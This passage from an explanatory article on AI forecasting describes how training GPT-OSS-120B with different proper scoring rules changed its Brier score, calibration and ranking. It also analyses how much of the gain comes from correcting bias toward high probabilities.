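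The penalty for contradictions made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. The related questions did not clearly improve accuracy either, since reading ten runs of the same question worked about as well. The full method's advantage over averaging ten runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so someone who only needs accurate answers to separate questions could start with averaging, which requires no training.

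### Training on outcomes

Training can also correct a model's forecasts before it writes them. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five ways of rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for its forecasts on 7,076 news questions. The model answered each question eight times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question. All five rewards were proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probability it believes.

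These are the results on 965 other questions, 28.5% of which resolved "yes". The last column is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
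| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Proper scoring rules have the same best forecast but penalize errors differently. Suppose a model forecasts 15% when the correct probability is 5%, and 60% when it is 50%. Each error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss. With the logarithmic score, the first error adds 0.051 and the second adds 0.020. With the Beta(8,8) score, which puts most of its weight near 50%, they add about 0.00005 and 0.014. With unlimited training, a model could correct both errors under any of these rules. In 200 training steps, however, Beta(8,8) provides almost no training signal for correcting the low forecast, which may be why the model trained with it kept most of its calibration error.

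The smaller differences in the table are less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times, the ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 with the logarithmic reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 with the Brier reward. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.03 on this many questions by chance alone.

All the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did. They may have become better at recognising unlikely events, or they may have learned that only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes". The ranking column helps separate these explanations, because lowering every forecast by the same amount wouldn't change the scores there. Those scores improved by 1 to 3 points, so the models gained some skill.

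However, most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the forecasts' average level. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the gain between less bias (forecasts too high or too low on average), less noise and more information. With the logarithmic reward, these changes lowered the Brier score by 6.1%, 2.6% and 1.3%, respectively. With the Brier reward, the reductions were 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%.

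As a rough check, an ECE of 0.110 means that the original forecasts were at most 11 percentage points too high on average. Removing a gap that large would lower the Brier score by 0.012, a little over half of the 0.021 improvement from the logarithmic reward. Fitting Platt scaling to the original model's forecasts on the same 7,076 questions would show how much of that improvement its two parameters can provide.

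Learning the base rate is useful when new questions resemble the training questions, as they did here. Reversing the test questions would show whether the models learned about the events or just learned to give lower numbers. Suppose the original model averaged 39.5% on the events and 60.5% on their opposites, and training only lowered its log-odds by a constant. The shift that corrects the first average to 28.5% would lower the second to about 48%, although 71.5% of the opposites came true.
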